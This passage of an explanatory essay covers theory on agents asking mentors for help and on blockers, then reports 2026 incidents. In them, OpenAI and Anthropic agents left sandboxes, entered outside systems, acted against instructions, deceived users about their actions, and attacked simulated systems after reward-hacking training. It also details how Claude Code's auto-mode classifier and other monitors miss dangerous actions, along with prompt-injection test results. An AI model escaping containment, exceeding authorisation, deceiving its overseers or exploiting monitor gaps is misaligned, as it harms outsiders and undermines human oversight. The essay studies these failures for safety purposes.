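where D is the largest distance between any two inputs it observes. If the Littlestone dimension is finite, σ drops out. With more than two actions, the bounds are multiplied by the number of actions. As T grows, both the total regret and the share of rounds with a question approach zero.

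The algorithm works as follows:

1. It keeps a list of policies that approximates the whole class and gives each a weight.
2. In a random share of rounds, it asks the mentor and lowers the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
3. In the other rounds, it picks a policy at random according to the weights and considers the action that policy recommends.
4. If the mentor has already chosen that action in a similar enough situation, the agent takes it. Otherwise, it asks.

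The regret is at most the number of mistakes multiplied by the largest regret that one mistake can add. The random questions limit the number of mistakes to roughly T^(1/(2n+1)). The similarity check limits the regret from each mistake to L × r, where r is the greatest distance that counts as similar, which the algorithm sets to T^(−2/(2n+1)). With n = 1 and a million rounds, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent makes about 100 mistakes that each add at most L/10,000, for a total of at most about L/100. The limit on total regret falls in longer runs, because the limit on each mistake's regret shrinks faster than the number of mistakes grows.

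The similarity check also triggers only a limited number of questions. Except when the recommended action was wrong, inputs that prompt a question and get the same answer must be more than r apart, and only a limited number of such points fit in the space. In this example, the agent asks roughly 100,000 questions, or one every ten rounds, mostly because of the random checks.

Local generalization fully protects the agent when every mistake is fatal, the mentor always picks the right switch, and L × r is less than 1, because two situations within r of each other then cannot have different right answers. Without local generalization, the agent might have to match the mentor exactly in every round. Plaut and colleagues prove that this is impossible in general, even with a finite VC dimension and inputs that are not too concentrated.

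### When actions have lasting effects

The 2024 theorem compares the agent and the mentor on the same inputs. In most real tasks, an agent's actions affect which situations it meets later, and it has to earn reward as well as avoid catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to such tasks. The agent has a single run without resets, and regret is the difference between its total reward and what the mentor would have earned from the same start. If the mentor would have reached a place that gives 1 point per step and the agent is stuck in one that gives none, regret grows by 1 point per step.

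The proof starts with an algorithm that learns to predict the mentor's actions when it sees the right answer after every round, then extends its guarantee to harder problems in three steps. First, the algorithm sees the answers in only a random share of rounds. If it sees one in ten, the limit on its mistakes rises at most about tenfold. Second, the agent also asks for help in unfamiliar situations, which keeps it from causing catastrophes. Third, Plaut and colleagues show that any algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophes in this way also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor, with no further changes.

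That last step separates two ways of losing reward. The agent may act worse than the mentor would in the same state, or it may have reached worse states. Local generalization limits both losses. Under its new form, if the agent reuses the mentor's answer from a nearby state, the probabilities of the next states change by at most L times the distance between the two states. Each reused answer can therefore move the agent only slightly away from the path the mentor would take.

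The algorithm also never uses payoffs, so its guarantee covers every payoff function that satisfies local generalization, including those based on the chance of reaching particular states. Plaut and colleagues use this to show that the lost reward is at most T + 1 times the regret in the catastrophe problem. That regret shrinks fast enough for the average loss per step to approach zero.

Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, the upper bounds on the average loss and on the share of steps on which the agent asks for help both fall as T^(−1/(2n+2)). The table shows what this implies for the requests for help.

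| Numbers needed to describe a situation (n) | Share of steps with a question after a million steps | Steps until the share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10^8 |
| 5 | 32% | 10^24 |
| 10 | 53% | 10^44 |

Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are weak when n is large. They suggest that starting with a set of recorded answers could reduce the number of questions considerably.

### An advisor who avoids traps

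In 2019, Kosoy proved a different guarantee, for agents that can outperform the person they ask. In delegative reinforcement learning, the agent either acts itself or delegates the action to an advisor. The advisor can be quite bad at the task, as long as it never takes an action that destroys long-term value and, in every state, has a probability above ε of taking an optimal action.

The agent starts with N hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor's behaviour, and one of them must be true. From time to time, it picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor would never take that action under any of the remaining hypotheses. If there is such a hypothesis, the action could lead to a trap, so the agent delegates. The advisor's choice then gives the agent information about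 which hypothesis is true. Since there is only a limited amount to learn, the number of delegations is also limited, to the order of

ln N / (ηε),

where η is the probability below which the agent discards a hypothesis.

As the discount factor γ approaches 1, the upper bound on regret falls as (1 − γ)^(1/4), while the number of delegations grows as (1 − γ)^(−1/4). If the agent plans 10,000 times further ahead, it delegates about ten times as many actions, and the bound on its regret falls to a tenth.

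The guarantee holds only if someone writes a finite list of hypotheses that includes the true one, and only for an environment with finitely many states. The regret bound grows at least as fast as N^1.5, where N is the number of hypotheses, which is a factor of 1,000 when N is 100. The agent can also discard the true hypothesis by mistake and then enter a trap. The probability of this is at most η(N − 1), or about 1% if N is 100 and η is 0.0001.

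### A pessimist with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, allow an infinite list of possible models of the world. The agent gives each model a probability, which it updates with experience. It takes the most probable models until their probabilities add up to more than β, say 95%, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case performance across these models. To decide whether to ask a mentor for help, it samples a model of the world and a model of the mentor from its beliefs. It lets the mentor act if the sampled models predict that the mentor would do sufficiently better than the agent's worst-case estimate, or if that estimate is zero.

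Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of asking approaches zero. Their safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened and that is simple enough for the agent's models to represent. The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time by its own action is at most

(1 − β) / w,

where w is the initial probability of one particular model. In that model, the world behaves exactly like the real one until E happens, and then all rewards are zero forever. Until E happens, its predictions are identical to those of the true model, so no evidence can rule it out. If β is high enough, the agent always takes this model into account and expects to earn nothing in the worst case if it causes E. It therefore chooses something else or asks the mentor.

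Nobody has to tell the agent what E is, so this would cover catastrophes the designers never thought of. But the agent needs extreme pessimism if w is small. If w is one in a million, β has to be at least 0.99999999 to keep the risk to 1%. The same argument applies to harmless new events, so the agent also avoids many of those.

The agent can still improve on the mentor by choosing better among familiar actions. If the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action that earns 1 point and one that earns half a point, the agent learns to choose the better one more than half the time.

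Cohen and Hutter describe a theoretical ideal, since the calculations are feasible only for very simple sets of models. Their performance result also sets no limit on how long the agent may take to perform at least as well as the mentor. It compares the two from the agent's current situation, so it does not count the lasting effects of the agent's earlier mistakes.

### What this means for blockers

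A developer could apply the 2024 theorem to the blocker, a use that Plaut and colleagues do not discuss. The blocker's input would be the state and the agent's proposed action, its two actions would be to allow or to block, and its mentor would be the human overseer. The blocker would allow an action only if the human had allowed something similar before. In HIRL, by contrast, an unfamiliar action can get through because it happens to receive a low danger score.

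The theorem would then apply even to an agent that looks for the blocker's weaknesses, because the inputs may depend on everything that has happened so far. But if only the VC dimension is finite, the theorem also requires that the inputs not become too concentrated. An agent that keeps returning to one weak spot, as in Road Runner, violates this condition. The developer would need a finite Littlestone dimension and a safe substitute for every blocked action.

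The negative theorem is another reason not to fix the number of calls to the human in advance. The number needed depends on how many different situations the agent meets and how regular the human's decisions are.

The measure of similarity is harder to supply. In Pong, two screens that differ by only a few pixels can require opposite decisions about the same move. If distance is measured by pixel differences, L has to be enormous and the guarantee is almost useless. Plaut and colleagues give a medical example, in which the risk of cancer jumps once a spot on an X-ray is larger than 3 mm. A suitable encoding would place spots of 3 and 3.1 mm far apart, but someone has to know that the difference matters.

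The algorithm needs the exact distance from the current situation to the nearest relevant one in which the mentor has answered, but it does not need the encoding or the value of L. Plaut and colleagues compare knowing this distance to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has yet built. A neural network that fails to detect that a situation is unfamiliar will not ask for help.

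Even a perfect detector would make the agent only about as safe as its mentor. If the mentor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in each round, it has a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 rounds without one, and an agent with no regret does no better. The theorems also assume that the mentor never tires and always answers before the agent has to act. In the 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to use AI for a task if no mentor is almost always safe at it.

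It also matters whether the agent asks for a demonstration or for approval. A mentor in these theorems shows what they would do, whereas an overseer judges what the agent proposes. Cohen and Hutter warn that a person may fail to recognise that a sequence of actions leads to disaster, even if it is so complicated that they would never carry it out themselves. Such a person could be a safe mentor but an unsafe overseer.

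The 2024 algorithm can also be impractical to run, because it stores a weight for every policy on its list. The list can contain up to (41/δ)^d policies, where δ is the allowed error of the approximation and d is the VC dimension. For a million rounds with n = 1, δ is 0.0001. If d is 10, the list could contain about 10^56 policies, far more than any computer can store.

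## Blocking the actions of language-model agents

The theorems about asking for help assume a mentor who always answers carefully and in time. Agents that write software often ask their users before running a risky command, but the users approve nearly every request. In 2026, the AI company Anthropic began using a classifier to make many of these decisions. Several incidents that year showed that an agent can harm outsiders even before its release.

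### When an action is a command

A language model produces text. It becomes an agent when a program runs some of that text as commands, for example to delete a file or send a message, and returns the results to the model. Each command is called a tool call. Developers train such agents partly by reinforcement learning, with rewards for completing tasks.

An agent with tools and network access can reach other people's computers while its developer is still training or testing it, whereas the worst an Atari agent could do during training was lose a game. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who compares this to a test flight crashing onto people on the ground.

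Some of these actions are irreversible. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal evaluation in which a model found a faster way to train a small language model. OpenAI had told it to report its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but it followed the benchmark's instructions to submit them publicly on GitHub, a code-sharing site. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other participants had already read it, and six later record entries cited it. Nobody was hurt, but OpenAI would also have been unable to take back a leaked password or a customer's medical file.

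Blocking the final upload would have been enough in that case. Other harms are harder to recognise from a single step. Suppose an office assistant copies a customer list to a temporary folder, compresses it, renames it "notes" and emails the file to an outside address. Each step is ordinary, and an overseer who sees only the last one has no reason to stop it. The overseer therefore has to consider everything the agent has done so far, not just the current state, as in HIRL. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion after its model took a series of steps that could each look acceptable but together led to an outcome nobody would have approved.

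Training can also make agents more persistent. According to OpenAI, earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, while the new one often kept trying. Rewarding the wrong behaviour may make this worse. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that it could cheat on. They then gave it simulated tools, with another language model making up the results, so its actions had no real effects. The model attacked simulated computer systems to get a better score. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not behave as badly.

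### Four kinds of safeguard

Developers have four main ways to limit what an agent does. They can have a program block an action before it takes effect, or they can require a person to approve it. They can monitor what the agent has done and stop it. Finally, they can run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, so that a harmful command affects nothing outside it.

Containment does not require judging individual actions, but it also rules out useful work. For example, an agent in a sealed sandbox cannot update a live website. Monitoring allows more time for judgement and can cover a whole session, but that judgement may come after the first harmful action.

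A late alarm is more useful when the harm takes longer to happen. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity through an expanded monitoring system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they entered Hugging Face's systems. An alarm that early could have prevented the break-in, although OpenAI already knew about the incident when it built the system.

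In September, a model in training gained access to the internet. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. An agent that issues one command every five seconds would issue 216 commands in those 18 minutes. A review that starts this quickly may prevent a long attack, but a single command can delete a database before it begins.

OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

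### Incidents and pauses in 2026

The main incidents differed in whether the agent was in training, in a test or in internal use.

| Incident | Setting | What the developer paused or added |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model acts against instructions (disclosed 20 July) | Limited internal use and an internal evaluation | Paused access, then restored it with monitoring of whole sessions |
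| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face (July) | Test of hacking ability | Paused some training for two weeks and expanded monitoring |
| Claude models enter real computer systems (disclosed 30 July) | Test by an outside organisation | Paused tests of hacking ability and some training, and added a blocking classifier |
| Claude Mythos 5 takes unauthorised actions online (disclosed 4 August) | Test by the UK AI Security Institute | Covered by the same measures |
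| OpenAI's research model gains limited internet access (20 September) | Training | Paused training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days |

OpenAI built the session monitoring after the first of these incidents. It reviews everything the model has done so far and can pause a session and prompt the user to review it. OpenAI tested it by rerunning tasks on which the model had previously misbehaved. It caught considerably more unwanted actions than the earlier safeguards, and OpenAI rated everything it missed as low severity. One missed command would have ended every process the model had permission to end on that machine if it had not timed out, so its low severity was partly luck.

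The agents that broke into Hugging Face included an internal prototype, which OpenAI (2026) deactivated afterwards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the company's August slowdown to this incident and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for models it meant to release and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

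Anthropic's incidents show the danger of relying on an agent's belief that it is in a simulation. The testers had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Anthropic suspects that the models interpreted signs of the real internet to fit their belief that they were in a simulation. It now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the instruction still applies if the sandbox fails.

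Anthropic's new classifier checks for attempts to leave a test environment. When it detects one, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks and added a similar classifier to them. By the end of August most of this training had resumed, but some environments were still paused.

Accounts differ on why OpenAI paused training in September. An Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), linked the pause to agents that had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites during the summer. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), linked it to the research model that gained internet access. OpenAI's later account,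 summarised in IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, supports the second explanation.

During the pause, OpenAI published guidelines for making a safety case for training, meaning an evidence-backed argument that a training run is safe enough to go ahead. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists their three parts as training the model to behave as intended, containing it, and monitoring it. The monitoring should be able to pause a run automatically before harm occurs. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model, and OpenAI says it is still working towards safety cases.

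OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a different model from the one in the September incident. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, it did so because the model was more deceptive about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking the user for permission. Such an agent is poorly suited to any scheme in which the agent decides when to ask for help.

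OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, and its *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the stronger containment. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), frontier models now train without live internet access because OpenAI cannot yet rely on them to behave well. OpenAI has thus tried to restore the conditions of the Atari experiments, in which nothing an agent did could affect the outside world. An added control can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had repaired those affecting the safeguards in use, but they had not verified this.

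By the end of November, the debate had turned to when developers should build more capable models at all. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports a proposal for industry-wide limits, the first of which would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks and, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), said the decision was unrelated to any incident.

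### A classifier that approves commands

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a blocker in everyday use. Claude Code is Anthropic's agent for programmers. By default it used to ask the user before it ran a command or changed a file. In auto mode, a second language model makes most of these decisions:

1. Tools that only read or search go ahead without a check, as do commands covered by a narrow rule that the user has set.
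2. Edits to files inside the user's project also go ahead, because the user can review them later.
3. For everything else, the classifier gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt.
4. If the quick answer is to block, the classifier reasons through the case step by step and makes the final decision.
5. After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to decide. If nobody is there to ask, the session ends.

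The classifier works from written instructions, which include more than 20 rules for blocking actions such as destroying data or sending it to strangers. It must also decide whether the user authorised the action. In one case, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (old versions of some code), and the agent tried to delete the copies on a shared server. The classifier is supposed to block this, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

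The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to get a command approved. It also doesn't receive the contents of files or web pages, since an outsider could have planted instructions there. As a result, it sometimes lacks information it needs. For example, if the agent cancels job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked it up or made it up.

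Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 tool calls from its employees' work, and misses on two sets of dangerous actions.

| Stage | False alarms on real tool calls | Misses on 52 real dangerous actions | Misses on 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick answer only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubles the misses. As with the threshold in HIRL, Anthropic had to choose between interrupting safe work and letting dangerous actions through more often.

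The 17% miss rate is based on about 9 misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases were all actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards, so dangerous actions that nobody noticed are missing. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the first stage, so the classifier may do worse on new ones.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It advises people to keep reviewing commands themselves where mistakes would be very harmful.

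Auto mode did much worse in a test with deliberately ambiguous tasks, which BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises. It missed 115 of 142 actions (81%) that went beyond what the user had authorised, and blocked 22 of 111 acceptable ones. The classifier judged 160 of the actions and missed 70% of the unauthorised ones among them, which implies 64 misses. The other 51 misses were actions such as file edits, which auto mode allows without a check, so a test of the classifier alone would not have counted them.

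Outside testing has also led to improvements in the classifier. The safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about its environment, such as whether a code repository is public. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Some of the attacks came from a set Anthropic had never seen, so the changes did more than fix known failures.

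Another outside company, Trajectory Labs, tested whether instructions hidden in web pages and other material could make coding agents do serious harm. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded on average without the extra safeguards, so the test gives little evidence about how well auto mode blocks attacks. It gives better evidence about the blocking in OpenAI's Codex, a competing product. In Codex, 19.03% of attacks on one model succeeded when it had full access, and 5.83% when an automatic reviewer checked its actions. Anthropic commissioned the test, and OpenAI has since updated its reviewer.

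### How carefully people read approval requests

Claude Code users approved 93% of permission requests according to Anthropic's first description of auto mode, and 97% according to its August report. A perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were safe, so these figures alone don't prove that people were careless. Other habits suggest that many users prefer not to be asked. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off, and by June nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that let certain commands run without approval.

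Anthropic directly tested people's attention to permission requests. A research company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it measured. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

| Who stopped the dangerous command | Number of cases |
|---|---|
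| Both the tester and the classifier | 137 |
| Only the classifier | 800 |
| Only the tester | 6 |
| Neither | 110 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands and the classifier stopped 89%. Requiring approval from both would have stopped only 6 more commands than the classifier alone. Testers also became less careful during a session, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early on but about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate stayed the same.

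The study probably underestimates how carefully people protect their own work, because the testers used code and a computer that belonged to the experiment. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it ran the comparison on its own product. Still, a tester who approves a plainly dangerous command after 50 harmless ones is behaving as one would expect of any overseer who rarely sees a dangerous command.

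Records of real use support the same conclusion. Anthropic looked at sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June and had a model grade the harm in each. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. However, users chose the mode themselves, and those who approved commands by hand may have been doing riskier work.

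People are more critical when they have more to judge. They rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed, but only 3% of individual requests. Some of the rejected plans were presumably unwanted rather than dangerous. Even so, asking people about a whole plan may use their attention better than asking about every command, and it shows them the sequence of steps instead of one step at a time.

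### What carries over from HIRL

Auto mode keeps HIRL's central idea of having a separate program check each risky action before it takes effect, whatever algorithm trained the agent. The two blockers differ in most other ways.

| | HIRL's blocker | Auto mode's classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Source of its judgement | Human decisions, including 120 catastrophic actions in Pong | A general language model with written rules |
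| What it sees | The current frame and the proposed action | The user's messages and the agent's commands |
| What happens after a block | A penalty, and in most games a substitute action | A reason and another attempt |
| What happens if every option is unsafe | In Road Runner, the least dangerous-looking action went ahead | A person decides or the session ends |

The last two differences come from the task, because most software, unlike a game of Pong, can wait for a decision. Doing nothing is therefore usually a safe substitute for a blocked action, and a false alarm does little more than make the agent try again. But some blocks can do harm, such as one that stops an agent from switching a server back on after switching it off for repair.

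A language model already has knowledge that HIRL's small network had to learn from examples. The classifier can recognise a command that erases a database without an agent first having to erase 120 of them. Developers can also extend the classifier to a new kind of danger by describing it in a sentence, whereas the 2017 blocker needed new labels and retraining. This removes most of the time that people spent waiting for catastrophes to occur in HIRL. Testing the classifier still requires real examples, and Anthropic had only 52.

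The classifier can't work out from general knowledge which server matters to a particular company. Someone has to supply such facts, and they were the main thing Anthropic added after Apollo's tests. The classifier may also make the same mistake as the agent about an unfamiliar system, because both are Claude models, whereas HIRL's blocker learned separately from its agent.

A catastrophic action in HIRL was never acceptable, but deleting a server's files may be what the user wants. The classifier therefore has to judge whether an action is permitted as well as whether it is dangerous, and it most often errs on permission. The actions closest to HIRL's definition are those that the classifier should never approve, even if the user asks, such as sending code or passwords to outsiders. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

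The classifier that Anthropic added to its reinforcement learning environments is HIRL's closest successor, because the agent learns while the classifier is in place. The agent could learn to exploit harmful actions that the classifier misses, as in Road Runner. Anthropic modified the classifier to avoid giving the model a reason to evade it. Ordinary use of Claude Code carries less of this risk because the model isn't rewarded for avoiding blocks, although it can still try to get around a block within a session.

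HIRL relies on human labels, which would have been very unreliable in the study of permission requests. If Anthropic had trained a blocker on the testers' decisions, 910 of the 1,053 dangerous commands would have been labeled "not blocked".
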